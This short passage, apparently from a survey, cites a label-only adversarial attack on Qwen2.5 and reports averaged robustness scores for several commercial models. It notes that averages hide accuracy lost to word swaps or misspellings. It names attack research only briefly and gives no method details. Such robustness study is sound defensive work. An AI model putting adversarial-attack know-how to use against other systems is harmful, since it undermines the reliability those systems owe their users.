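*OASIS* (2026) attacks Qwen2.5 using only its predicted labels, both as a prompted model and after fine-tuning. *aiXamine* (2026) reports adversarial-robustness scores, averaged over ten tests, of 77.2 for Gemini 3, 71.6 for GPT-5, 62.6 for GPT-4o and 61.6 for Claude 4.5. These averages don't show how much accuracy each model loses to a swapped word or a misspelling.
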